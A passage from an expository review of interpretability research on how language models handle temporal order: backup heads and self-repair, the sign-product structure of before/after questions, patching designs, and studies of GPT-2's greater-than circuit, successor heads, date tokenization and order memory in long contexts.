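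A further problem is that other components can make up for the loss. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads, which they called *backup name mover heads*, copied the name instead. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same phenomenon for whole attention layers during factual recall, and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it for single heads in ordinary text across several families of models. In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, so the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The amount made up varied greatly between tokens, and perhaps 30% of it came from the step that rescales the residual stream before the output.

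Both main heads and their backups can look unimportant, because a backup takes over when the main head is removed and does little while the main head is present. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. In the paper's version of the drink task, removing the three name movers changed the logit difference by only 0.28 out of 2.57. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together. The ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

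In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that no "backup" part switches on when a key component is removed. On a true/false task in four models, they gradually varied the signal in a key component from its normal value (+1) through no signal (0) to its value from the opposite prompt (−1). For 68 of the 81 later directions they tested, the contribution to the answer changed linearly with that signal. Most of the 68 already opposed the key component in the unmodified model, and their opposition weakened as its signal did. This weakening looks like repair if one only compares the model with and without the component.

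The evidence from GPT-2 small is mixed. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight line. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that three of the four backups that most resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, so they seem to be ordinary contributors working in parallel. The effect of another backup did grow, from 0.05 to 0.31.

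A head may therefore matter even if removing it barely changes a before/after answer. It may share the work with other heads, and only removing them together would reveal this. Single-head ablation could overlook more of these heads in large models. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), a study of how models represent time horizons, found that patching and single-head ablation disagreed more as models grew, which would fit with partly redundant heads sharing the work.

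### Why the answer is a product of three signs

Yes/no questions about order have a simple structure that makes patching results easy to misread. Take the text "The concert took place before the parade" and the question "Was the concert before the parade?" Three things can change, and each can be written as +1 or −1:

- c, the connective in the text: +1 for "before", −1 for "after";
- q, the connective in the question: +1 for "before", −1 for "after";
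- e, the event order: +1 if the text and the question name the events in the same order, −1 if they don't.

If the events are brief and happened at different times, the right answer is

y = c × q × e,

where +1 means yes and −1 means no. Suppose the text is "The parade took place after the concert" and the question is still "Was the concert before the parade?" Then c = −1, q = +1 and e = −1, so y = +1, and the answer is yes. Changing any one sign reverses the answer, and changing any two leaves it alone.

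No weighted sum of the three signs can do this. Suppose that some score s = w₀ + w₁c + w₂q + w₃e were positive whenever the answer is yes and negative whenever it is no. Then s × c × q × e would be positive for all eight combinations of signs, and so would its total over the eight. But a sign multiplied by itself is 1, so that total is

w₀ Σcqe + w₁ Σqe + w₂ Σce + w₃ Σcq.

Each of these sums has four terms of +1 and four of −1, so each is zero. The total is therefore zero, which contradicts the assumption that it is positive.

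Adding products of two signs to the score doesn't help, because their totals cancel in the same way. If the third sign is equally likely to be +1 or −1, knowing the other two doesn't help predict the answer. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) proves this for the three-way exclusive-or function, which is the same function written with zeros and ones. Averaging it over any one input always gives one half.

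The logit difference is roughly a weighted sum of what the components have added to the residual stream, so if every component carried only one sign, the model could not answer all eight versions correctly. Some component has to combine the signs. An attention head could do this if one sign determined which position it attends to and another determined the information at that position. An MLP could do it because its output is nonlinear in its input. The model might first combine c and e to compute which event came first and then bring in the question, but other ways of combining the signs would also work.

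An experiment that changes only the connective in the text can't reveal any of this. With q and e fixed at +1, the formula reduces to y = c, so the connective and the answer always change together. Patching a head that has only copied "after" would therefore have the same effect as patching one that has already computed the answer "no".

### Three kinds of pair

The solution is to use several kinds of prompt pair. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, argues that the choice of the second prompt largely defines the task. The drink task provides good evidence for this. Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the three name movers when they corrupted the second mention of the giver's name, but nearly every method found all three when they instead changed the two names at the start of the sentence.

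Wang and colleagues had already used different pairs of sentences to show that certain early heads mainly pass on the repeated name's position in the sentence, rather than the name itself. Patching in these heads' output from sentences where the position signal differed caused at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the heads they feed, compared with less than 8% when the sentences had different names in the same positions.

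For before and after, the question can stay fixed as "Was the concert before the parade?" while the text changes in three ways:

| What changes | Text | c | e | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | The concert took place before the parade. | +1 | +1 | yes |
| connective | The concert took place after the parade. | −1 | +1 | no |
| event order | The parade took place before the concert. | +1 | −1 | no |
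| both | The parade took place after the concert. | −1 | −1 | yes |

The last text is the converse of the first.

Suppose a researcher runs the first text and patches in one component's activation from another. If the component carries only the connective, the patch replaces c and leaves e at +1, so the answer becomes the value of c in the other text. The answer flips if the other text has "after". This happens even when the other text is the converse, whose correct answer is also "yes", because the model in effect combines the connective of one sentence with the event order of the other. If the component carries the finished answer, patching from the converse has no effect because both answers are "yes".

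The table below gives invented logit differences, yes minus no, for idealised components. Without a patch, the difference is +2.0.

| What the component carries | Patch from changed connective | Patch from changed event order | Patch from both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the connective | −1.5 | +2.0 | −1.5 |
| the event order | +2.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| the finished answer | −1.5 | −1.5 | +2.0 |
| none of these | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |

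The connective and the finished answer look the same in the first column of numbers and different in the other two.

The normalised effect doesn't work for the converse. The correct answer is "yes" for both texts, so the clean and corrupted logit differences are nearly equal, and the formula divides by a number close to zero. The plain change in logit difference is a better measure. Dividing it by the average gap between clean and corrupted for the connective pairs puts all the results on one scale.

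The model must also be able to do the task. If it relies on mention order instead, patching will reveal little about how it handles connectives. Even a competent model may favour "yes" or a recent word. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues discuss a similar problem with asking which of two animals is bigger. Adding prompts that ask which is smaller cancels out, on average, a preference for the more common word, and swapping the animals cancels out a preference for the more recent one. They also warn that averaging can make an explanation look better than it is if errors in opposite directions cancel, so it is safer to look at the individual pairs as well.

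In practice, a single head will rarely reverse an answer by itself, so it is better to compare the pattern of shifts across many events and prompts. The patched position also matters. Patching only the first noun from the text with the changed event order is like giving the model "The parade took place before the parade", which has no sensible answer. The test works better on both nouns together, or on components at the end of the prompt.

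One ambiguity remains. A component that carries the connective and the event order side by side, without combining them, will behave exactly like one that carries the finished answer, since a patch from the converse changes both signs and their product stays the same. Patching the whole residual stream is especially likely to run into this. Smaller patches can help, because one head may turn out to carry c and another e. (Patching a single direction within an activation can be misleading in its own way.)

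Pairs that change only the question help distinguish components that represent the order of events from components that represent the answer. The activation of a component that represents "the concert came first" should be the same for either question, while the activation of one that represents "yes" should change. If the text comes before the question, activations at the text's positions can't depend on the question, so the answer can only appear at later positions.

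### Where noising, denoising and gradients go wrong

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a formula for how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the model, which they call the interaction:

interaction = clean − denoised − noised + corrupted.

Each term is the model's score in one run. Suppose a head carries only the connective, and the score is +1 for yes and −1 for no. If the texts differ only in the connective, the clean and denoised runs score +1, the noised and corrupted runs score −1, and the interaction is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. If the corrupted text is the converse, both unpatched runs score +1 and both patched runs score −1. The interaction is then 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, even though replacing the entire text would not change the answer. With the same two texts, a head that carries the finished answer gives +1 in all four runs, so the interaction is 0.

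Single-word swaps are easy to interpret because they involve only small interactions, but they leave out the case that shows whether the model has already combined the connective with the event order.

Converse pairs can also make the gradient estimate wrong. Suppose a component carries both c and e, with q = +1, so that y = c × e. At the first text both signs are +1, and y changes by one unit for each unit of change in either sign. A patch from the converse lowers each sign by 2, to −1. Attribution patching adds the two effects and predicts a shift of −4, but the true shift is 0, because (−1) × (−1) is still +1. Zhang and Wang's additional term is +4, which removes the error, and their warning score is 1. A real network is more complicated than this product, so the correction would not be exact.

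*Explaining Explanations* (2020) describes a related failure in a network with two inputs that gives a high output only when exactly one is on. A standard gradient method gave identical explanations for "both on" and "both off", and only a measure of the interaction between the inputs distinguished the two cases. For converse pairs, gradient estimates can suggest which heads to examine, but only real patches can show whether the answer flips.

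## Which attention heads carry before and after?

In July 2026, Yang and colleagues published the most direct study of this question. They asked language models about the order of two events and used path patching to find which attention heads the answers depended on. Only a small share of the heads mattered. Some of these attended to temporal keywords, which presumably include "before" and "after", and others to delimiters such as full stops.

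The researchers then tested these heads by ablating them and by adjusting how strongly the heads attended to particular tokens while the model was running. Adjusting the attention made the models more accurate. Yang and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that they have found the mechanism the models use to order events.

### What an attention pattern leaves open

A head that carries the connective would have to attend to it, or to a later token that already holds a copy. But an attention pattern shows only where a head gets its information, and the vector at "before" can hold more than the word. In "The concert took place before the parade", an earlier head may already have copied "concert" to that position. The word can also occur twice, once in the text and once in the question, and the right answer depends on both. Heads that attend to the first "before" and heads that attend to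 the second would all count as keyword heads, although the two groups contribute different signs to the answer.

Delimiter heads are harder to interpret. The full stop after "The concert took place before the parade" follows both events and the connective, so its vector can hold the complete order, and a later head could read it there. But a head's attention weights always add up to one, so a head that contributes nothing useful on a prompt must still attend to something, and that may be the full stop. Patching with the three kinds of prompt pair could show whether a delimiter head carries the order of events or has no useful effect.

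### Does better accuracy reveal the normal mechanism?

Suppose a model mostly orders events by which is mentioned first and gives the connective little weight. If a researcher forces some heads to attend strongly to "after", the model may well answer more questions correctly. But this improvement would come from changing how the model works, so it would reveal little about how the unmodified model works.

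Something similar happened when Gould, Ho and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". The most important head for this task, 9.1 (head 1 in layer 9, counting from 0), turns Monday into Tuesday. On average, it gives the day only 21% of its attention and much more to the marker that opens the text. When the researchers forced the head to attend only to the day, the model gave the right answer a higher probability than usual. This improvement doesn't show that the head normally concentrates on the day.

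Numbers are an even clearer example. The intact model was bad at giving the next number in a similar prompt, and got worse as the numbers grew. Yet a very small part of the model, built around head 9.1 and forced to attend to the number, answered 83 of 100 prompts correctly. GPT-2 small therefore has a head that can count upwards, but makes poor use of it on these prompts.

The improvement Yang and colleagues report shows that the heads they found *can* steer the model towards the right answer. It also suggests that the unmodified model doesn't use them fully, since otherwise there would be little to gain. Their path patching and ablation are better evidence about the normal mechanism, because both start from the model's usual behaviour and disturb it. Another useful test would compare prompts without changing the model. If the model normally relies on these heads, they should attend to the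 connective more strongly on questions it answers correctly than on those it gets wrong.

### "Because" and "so"

In *Causal Interventions on Causal Paths*, Lee, Lum and colleagues (2024) did a similar study of how GPT-2 small processes "because" and "so", in sentences such as "Alice went to the craft fair because she wants to buy handmade gifts". They concluded that the model handles the syntax of cause and effect in its first two or three layers and the meaning in later ones. If the same were true of "before" and "after", the early layers would be the place to look for the heads that carry them.

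The evidence for the claim about syntax is weaker than it sounds, because it comes from attention patterns alone. For each head, the researchers computed

P_c = attention between the cause and the effect / all attention in the sentence.

Heads that scored highly on this measure were concentrated in the first two or three layers. But tokens cannot attend to later ones, so P_c measures how much the second clause attends to the first, and a head can do that whether or not the connective is "because". In a sentence with seven tokens on each side of the connective, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the current token and everything before it would score 0.28, and replacing "because" with "and" would not change the score.

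Lee and colleagues also measured attention to the connective itself, which seems closer to the question of which heads carry the word. Those heads were spread across the layers, with some concentration in the earlier ones. (As printed, the formula for this measure adds up the attention that the connective pays to other tokens, rather than the attention it receives, so it is unclear exactly what the result means.)

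To study meaning, the researchers used activation patching. They took templates such as "John had to [action] because he is going to the [location]" and replaced the location or object to make the sentence nonsensical. Heads 11.2, 10.0 and 8.8 had the largest effects in most templates. This experiment finds heads that respond to whether the action suits the place. It cannot show which heads carry "because", since the word appears in both versions of each sentence.

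Miao and Kan (2025) offer a better comparison in *Discursive Circuits*, because they did change the connective. In their task, a model must complete a text to fit a stated relation between its parts, and the prompts in each pair differ only minimally. Using activation patching in GPT-2, they found that about 0.2% of the network was enough to recover the behaviour. This makes it plausible that a connective such as "before" also acts through a small part of the model, although a question about order requires the model to pick out one of two events it has already seen, rather than produce new text such as a suitable reason after "because".

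### How GPT-2 chooses a later year

The first detailed findings about order in language models came from studies of calendar sequences, in which 1733 follows 1732 and Tuesday follows Monday. A model can memorize these sequences because their order is the same in every text.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. They used 120 nouns for things that last, such as "war" and "pilgrimage", and avoided years that GPT-2 treats as a single token. To score the model, they added up the probabilities it gave to later years and subtracted those it gave to the rest:

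probability difference = Σ p(y) for y > 32 − Σ p(y) for y ≤ 32.

Over 10,000 prompts with different start years, the average was 81.7%. If two-digit numbers had received all the probability, about 91% of it would have gone to later years. The model also gave more probability to fairly short durations, with probabilities falling off 15 to 20 years after the start year.

To find the circuit, Hanna and colleagues made a second version of every prompt in which the start year ended in 01. If a component that normally promotes years after 32 receives the second version, it will promote years after 01, some of which are wrong answers to the original prompt. The team applied path patching to one component at a time, working backwards from the output.

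The components that affected the output most directly were the last four MLPs, in layers 8 to 11, together with attention head 9.1. An MLP can't retrieve anything from earlier tokens, so something else had to bring the start year to the end of the prompt. A second round of path patching found that seven heads in layers 5 to 9 did this. The full process has two steps:

1. From the final position, the heads attend to the "32" in "1732" and copy it there. The token that their output promotes most strongly is 32 itself, so at this stage the model has the start year but no comparison.
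2. The MLPs turn "32" into a preference for higher numbers. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of all the years after the start year, and MLP 11 mainly raises the first 50 or so. MLP 8 works mostly through the other three. Disrupting its direct effect on the output lowered performance by 14%, while disrupting its effect through the later MLPs lowered it by 39%.

The second step requires multiple neurons. Each MLP neuron raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others in a fixed pattern, and its activation changes only the pattern's strength. A single neuron therefore can't move the boundary between right and wrong years to match the start year. When Hanna and colleagues added up the contributions of the ten most important of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons, the result was already a rough version of "greater than".

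The researchers tested the whole circuit by feeding the 01 prompts to everything outside it. The probability difference was 72.7%, nearly nine tenths of its original value. When they instead fed those prompts only to the circuit, the difference fell to −36.6%, meaning the model preferred years that were too early.

It is less clear how the MLPs represent the years. At the end of the prompt, the vectors for different start years lie in chronological order along a curve. Removing the dimensions that contain this curve had little effect, even though it looks like an ideal basis for comparing years. The probability difference was still 64.7% after removing all the information about the year that a linear method could extract from the heads' output.

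### The wrong direction

Hanna and colleagues also tried the circuit on other prompts, some of which called for an earlier or smaller number. These prompts are the closest the study comes to testing "before" and "after".

| Prompt | Right continuation | What GPT-2 small preferred | Same circuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17 | above 32 | above 32 | nearly the same |
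| The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17 | below 32 | above 32 | yes |
| The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7 | below 32 | above 32 | yes |
| 1732 is smaller than 17 | above 32 | 32 | no |

In the first row, the original circuit alone recovered 98.8% of the model's performance. The second row contains the same verbs in the opposite order, so the answer should be an earlier year, but the model used the same circuit and got it wrong. In the fourth row, the circuit could have provided the right answer, but the model relied on other heads and MLPs instead and repeated the number.

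The start year sets the boundary, and the direction is always "later". The prompt's wording affects whether the circuit is active, but "ended" and "started" do not reverse its output. To complete "The war ended in 1732 and started in" correctly, a model would need a second circuit for earlier years or a way to reverse the first one's output. GPT-2 small apparently has neither for these prompts, though larger models may.

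### From Monday to Tuesday

Weekdays are a simpler case because there is only one right answer. GPT-2 small correctly completes prompts like "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" for all seven days. To see what each head contributes, Gould, Ho and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final unembedding step to a component's output alone to show which tokens that component promotes.

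Head 9.1 was the only head that promoted the correct next day above the other six on every prompt. It also promoted some irrelevant tokens, so it could not complete the task alone. Head 10.3 puts 71% of its attention on the day in the prompt and copies it, so given Monday it promotes Monday. This promotes the wrong day, but it also pushes the model towards days of the week in general. The MLP in layer 9 seems to correct for the copying by lowering the score of the day in the prompt.

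The researchers checked this account by reducing the model to the MLP in layer 0, heads 9.1 and 10.3, and the MLP in layer 9, and forcing both heads to attend to the day. This version got all seven days right. Without the MLP in layer 9, it failed on Sunday, where the copied day was too strong, and on Monday, where it produced a form of "Tuesday" without the preceding space. The same parts also worked for months, which the researchers had not considered when choosing the parts. The only mistake was "Aug" instead of "August".

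This tiny model doesn't include the word "tomorrow" because forcing the attention takes its place. To find out what the word does in the full model, Gould, Ho and colleagues added or subtracted multiples of the vector for "tomorrow" in the residual stream just before layer 9, then measured how much head 9.1 attended to the day.

| Change to the "tomorrow" vector | Attention of head 9.1 to the day |
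|---|---|
| subtract 5 times the vector | 0.03 |
| subtract the vector | 0.15 |
| no change | 0.21 |
| add 5 times the vector | 0.59 |
| add 100 times the vector | 0.75 |

Subtracting the vector also made the right answer less probable. In this experiment, "tomorrow" controls how much information about the day passes through head 9.1. The study didn't repeat the experiment with other words, such as "yesterday" or "week", so it doesn't establish that only "tomorrow" has this effect. It also doesn't identify which earlier heads carry "tomorrow" from its own position to the end of the prompt. Those heads would be the nearest equivalent of a head that carries "before".

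### Successor heads

Head 9.1 has counterparts in many other models. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) found heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models that map an item in a familiar sequence to the next one. The models had from 31 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Their test ignores attention and asks only what a head would write if it attended to a given token. For a token t, it computes

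scores = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E(t)).

Here W_E maps the token to its first vector, MLP₀ is the MLP in the first layer, W_OV is the head's copying matrix (W_O times W_V), and W_U converts the result to a score for every token. If t is "Monday", the head passes when "Tuesday" scores higher than any other day. The researchers tested the heads on eight kinds of sequence, including numbers up to 200, months, letters and words such as "first" and "second". A *successor head* is one that passes for more than half of all tokens. Such heads are rare within a model. In Pythia-1.4B, the best head scored eight times as high as the runner-up.

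The same head can handle days, months and numbers because the model represents them in a partly shared way. Gould, Ong and colleagues learned to split a token's vector into one part for its position in a sequence and another for which sequence it belongs to. Combining the "second" part of "February" with the weekday part of "Monday" should give the vector for "Tuesday". On pairs of tokens held out from training, the combined vector matched the right token every time. Given these combined vectors, the successor head produced the right next token in 90% of cases.

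They then looked for finer structure with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. They found ten directions, which they called *mod 10 features*, one for each possible last digit. The feature for 2, for example, is active for "2", "32", "172", "second", "twelve" and "February". A probe trained only on numbers to predict their last digit also worked for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as months and number words.

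These features influence what the head does. Replacing the feature for 5 with the feature for 7 in the vector for "fifth" makes the head promote "eighth", as it would for "seventh". Edits towards a higher digit worked in 89% of cases for numbers from 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. They did not work for weekdays or letters, so the mod 10 features explain a good deal about how the head counts, but not how it handles those two sequences.

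Successor heads also do other things. On ordinary text, the main one in Pythia-1.4B helped to complete acronyms and sometimes promoted an item further along in a sequence than the next one. Successions accounted for 27% to 38% of the head's measured benefit, according to the measures that included its direct effect on the output. Across 64 numbered-list prompts, though, it was always the head that contributed most directly to the next number.

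Head 9.1 in GPT-2 small also has more than one use. It moves weekdays forward, and Hanna and colleagues independently found it in the circuit for later years. A label such as "successor head" or "temporal head" describes what a head does on some prompts, so ablating the head on other prompts may affect a different function.

### What about "yesterday"?

Neither study reports a test of "yesterday", which a successor head probably could not handle in the same way as "tomorrow".

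Compare "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" with "If today is Monday, yesterday was". The two prompts are identical up to and including "Monday", and information only flows forwards, so the vector at "Monday" is the same in both. What a head collects from this position is

a · W_OV · x,

where x is the vector at "Monday" and a is the attention it receives. W_OV is fixed after training and x is the same, so only a can change, and a lies between 0 and 1. If W_OV · x promotes Tuesday, a smaller a will promote Tuesday less, but no value of a will turn it into Sunday. The word "yesterday" could turn the head down, and then some other part of the model would have to supply the previous day. (In principle, the head could also collect information from "yesterday" or a later token, if earlier layers had copied the day there.)

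The weights of the successor heads also favor one direction. In Pythia-1.4B, the head gives higher scores to later items in a sequence than to earlier ones. Gould, Ong and colleagues noticed this because their edits often failed to move a token backwards. For numbers in the twenties, about two thirds of these edits produced an answer roughly ten too high. The mod 10 features themselves show no such bias, so it must come from other information about the number. On a prompt that asks for the previous day or a smaller number, this head would tend to push the model in the wrong direction unless something limited its influence.

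In "The day before Monday is", the connective precedes "Monday", so by the middle layers the vector at "Monday" may already contain information from "before". A head that collects this vector could then produce a different day from the one it gives for "The day after Monday is". The two ways to ask for Sunday may therefore need different mechanisms, which makes them a good pair for a paraphrase test.

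### Dates in several pieces

Calendar dates create a further problem, because tokenizers often split them without regard to day, month and year. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) gives the example "10271606", which stands for 27 October 1606. Llama 3's tokenizer splits it into "102", "716" and "06", while Qwen's makes each digit a separate token. A model has to put the pieces back together before it can tell whether this date is earlier than another.

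Models tend to be less accurate when their tokenizers break up dates more severely. The correlation was −0.61 across six models and four historical periods, which isn't particularly strong, partly because the models differ greatly in size. Punctuation also improves accuracy. GPT-4o-mini answered 71.2% of questions correctly when dates had slashes, as in DD/MM/YYYY, and 61.2% when the same digits ran together.

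To find where a model combines the pieces of a date, Bhatia and colleagues gave four Qwen2.5 models pairs of dates written in different formats. In half the pairs, both dates named the same day. At each layer, they trained a probe on the final token's vector to tell matching pairs from the others, and they recorded the first layer whose probe was right at least 80% of the time.

| Model size (parameters) | Dates from 1600 to 2010 | Dates from 2010 to 2025 |
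|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | layer 12 (50% of the way through) | never |
| 1.5 billion | layer 15 (54%) | layer 16 (57%) |
| 3 billion | layer 8 (22%) | layer 21 (58%) |
| 7 billion | layer 4 (14%) | layer 17 (61%) |

The paper concludes that larger models reassemble dates earlier. Its results support this for older dates, except in the smallest model, but not for recent dates, where three of the models needed almost the same share of their layers. A probe also shows only that the information is present at a layer, and the model may not use it there.

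The researchers also tried to find the order in which a model joins the pieces. In one example, Llama 3 had to judge whether 03122025 is a valid date. The highest-scoring path went through "25", "220" and "031" and ended at "yes", all in layers 26 and 27. Across 100 dates in six formats, the paths varied with the format and mostly did not follow the year, month, day order that the researchers assume people use.

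This result deserves caution because the method scores possible paths partly on whether their steps follow the order of tokens in the prompt, which favours some orders over others. Bhatia and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not evaluated the method for this use. The tasks test whether a model can tell if two dates are the same or if a date is valid, which comes before any judgement of earlier or later.

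Putting the pieces of a date together may be the main difficulty in only some languages. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how well different properties of a model predict its performance. In widely used languages, the best predictor was how close the model's internal representation of time was to a straight line. In languages with little training data, how dates were split was a better predictor.

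### Reading a word, taking a step and comparing two times

These studies describe components with quite different jobs. A head that reads a relation word collects "before" or "after" and passes it on. A successor head takes one item in a familiar sequence and produces the next. A comparing component takes two times and produces information about which is earlier. All three might appear in a list of "temporal heads", but they should respond differently when a researcher changes the prompt:

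| Change to the prompt | Reads the relation word | Steps along a sequence | Compares two times |
|---|---|---|---|
| swap "before" and "after" | output changes | output may get stronger or weaker, but still points to the next item | no change |
| move every date forward by a week | no change | output changes | no change |
| exchange the dates of the two events | no change | output changes if the head attends to one event's date | output changes |

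A real head may combine the ideal cases in the table, but the table still shows which experiments would distinguish them. For example, if a text dates a concert to 9 May and a parade to 12 May, moving both a week later keeps the concert first. The change should therefore affect the output of a component that carries the dates, but not of one that carries only the result of the comparison.

Even the circuit for later years is only a partial example of comparison. Its prompts contain a single year, which the MLPs compare with all possible continuations at once. Hanna and colleagues did not test prompts that give two years and ask for a name, such as a question about which of two treaties is older. To answer that question, the model must keep track of which year belongs to which treaty, compare the years and turn the result into a name.

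A sentence's content determines which of the three jobs the model has to do. "The parade took place the day after the concert, which was on Monday" requires a model to read "after" and then step from Monday to Tuesday. "The concert took place before the parade" has no dates and no familiar sequence, so a successor head or a circuit for comparing years cannot help. The model has to read "before" and connect it to the right two events. Of the studies described here, only the one by Yang and colleagues looked for heads that do this.

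## How does a model recall which of two passages it read first?

The positions of two events in a text can also indicate their order, even when the text doesn't use "before", "after" or a date. If a novel has a dinner in chapter 4 and an inquest in chapter 9, a reader who remembers roughly where each scene came will usually order them correctly. A language model with the whole novel in its context could do the same if something inside it records how far into the text each passage appeared.

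Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) found such a record in two models and traced its use to a single attention head in each (*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*).

### The task

The model reads all of Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, about 60,000 words, followed by two 50-word passages from it labelled A and B. It then has to say which appeared first in the book. The researchers removed chapter numbers, dates and similar markers from the text. They presented every pair twice, swapping the labels the second time, and averaged the probabilities so that a bias towards answering "A" could not improve the model's score.

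The study compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 70B models with 97 people from the reading site Goodreads who had finished the novel within the previous 30 days. These readers made 990 judgements from memory. On the 296 pairs that both people and models judged, accuracy was close to chance for neighbouring passages and rose with distance, with both models reaching 70% or more when the passages were far apart. The 8B model did not differ significantly from people at any distance, and the 70B model beat them only on passages 16,000 to 24,000 words apart. The match in accuracy may be partly a coincidence, because the people had read the book days or weeks earlier, while the models had the full text in their input.

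A blurred record of position would produce this rise. Suppose that a reader recalls each passage's position with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The probability of correctly ordering two passages that are Δ words apart is then

Φ(Δ / (√2 · σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ were 20,000 words (an invented figure), accuracy would be 53% at a distance of 2,000 words and 76% at 20,000.

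But the rise in accuracy with distance doesn't by itself show that a model stores positions. Distant scenes are also easier to order by reasoning about the plot, since a murder has to come before its solution, and the models may have seen the novel in training. To rule out both explanations, Pink and colleagues cut the book into blocks of four sentences and shuffled the blocks in four different ways, so that the right answer was the order in the shuffled text. Neither model's accuracy changed significantly, and the effect of distance remained.

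*Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2024), which used an earlier version of the task, also suggests that models rely on the text in the prompt. Models without the book in the prompt stayed below 60% accuracy, and further training on the books did not help. When a search system selected chunks of the book for the prompt, accuracy was only 55% to 67%, partly because the chunks could be in the wrong order. With the right chunks in the right order, Llama 3 8B reached about 90%. Long contexts made the task harder. Mixtral-8x22B averaged 95% on excerpts of up to 2,500 words but 79% on excerpts of 10,000 and 20,000 words.

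### Finding a direction for position

To find where a model stores position, the 2026 study looked at what each attention head collects. A head's output here means the weighted average o_i = Σ_j A_ij · v_j of its value vectors, v_j = W_V · x_j, before the matrix W_O converts it. Each test passage occurs twice in the prompt, once in the book and once in the question, so the researchers computed two averages per head:

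- at reading, the average of the head's value vectors over the passage's tokens in the book;
- at recall, the average of the head's outputs over the same tokens when they appear again in the question.

They then looked for a direction in these vectors that tracks position. They divided a document of 60,000 random nouns into 50-word passages and took the first principal component of the passages' averages, which is the direction along which the averages differ most. Random nouns have no plot, so position is the main thing that changes steadily from start to finish. They used the true order of the passages only to decide which end of the direction meant "early".

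The next step was to test the direction on other texts: a transcript from the House of Commons and the four shuffled novels. Projecting a passage's average onto the direction gives a single number. Sorting the passages by this number gives a predicted order, which the researchers compared with the true order using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

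A perfect order gives 1 and a random one gives about 0. A value of 0.6 means 80% of pairs are in the right order.

During reading, value vectors in several layers ordered the passages well, and the best were in layers 2 and 8 of the 8B model and layer 14 of the 70B model. During recall, the one head that stood out was L8H11 (head 11 in layer 8) in the 8B model and L14H21 in the 70B model.

At recall, a head's output can contain a passage's position for two reasons. The head may fetch it from its own value vectors in the book, or an earlier layer may already have written it into the residual stream at the question. To find heads of the first kind, Pink and colleagues gave a high score only to those for which the same direction works both at reading and at recall. L8H11 and L14H21 scored far higher than the rest. While the model reads a passage in the question, L8H11 puts 64% of its attention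 on that passage's original location in the book, and L14H21 puts 39% there.

In the 8B model, four heads share each set of value vectors, so three other heads can read the same stored positions as L8H11. L8H11 must therefore differ from those three in where it attends.

### Removing the direction and amplifying it

To test whether the models use this direction, the researchers removed it from the head's output. If o is the output and ŵ is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new output is

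õ = o − (o · ŵ) ŵ.

For example, if o = (3, 4) and ŵ = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The part along ŵ is gone and the rest is unchanged. The researchers did this only at the tokens of the two passages in the question, so it didn't affect how the model processed the book.

Accuracy fell by 10 to 15% in both models, to nearly chance. Average accuracy was therefore modest to begin with, because it includes many pairs of nearby passages. The intervention was very small, affecting one direction in one head at about a hundred words, and the same treatment of other heads had much less effect. In the 8B model, Pink and colleagues tested every head, each with its own direction for position, and only L8H11 was necessary for high accuracy. In the 70B model they tested 180 heads, and removing the directions of some of the others improved accuracy.

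They also scaled the direction instead of removing it:

õ = o + (α − 1)(o · ŵ) ŵ.

Here α = 0 removes the component along ŵ, α = 1 leaves it unchanged, and values above 1 amplify it. In the 8B model, setting α to 1.75 raised accuracy by up to 9%, though the removal result is better evidence about the unmodified model. Swapping the two passages' components along ŵ would be a more specific test than removing or amplifying them, because it should reverse the answer.

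### Does the code come from the position encoding?

Most current models, including Llama, receive explicit information about position through rotary position encoding (RoPE). An attention head sets its weights by comparing the current token's query vector with the key vector of each earlier token. RoPE rotates both vectors by angles that grow with position, so the comparison depends on how far apart the tokens are. RoPE does not rotate the value vectors, so any position information in them must arise another way.

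Part of the explanation may be that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over everything so far, and the first token carries a distinctive marker. At position 10 the marker makes up a tenth of the head's output, and at position 1,000 it makes up a thousandth, so later layers could read the position from the strength of the marker. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the first attention layer can recover positions exactly without any position encoding. It also shows that RoPE speeds up training, but that a trained model can do without it after brief further training.

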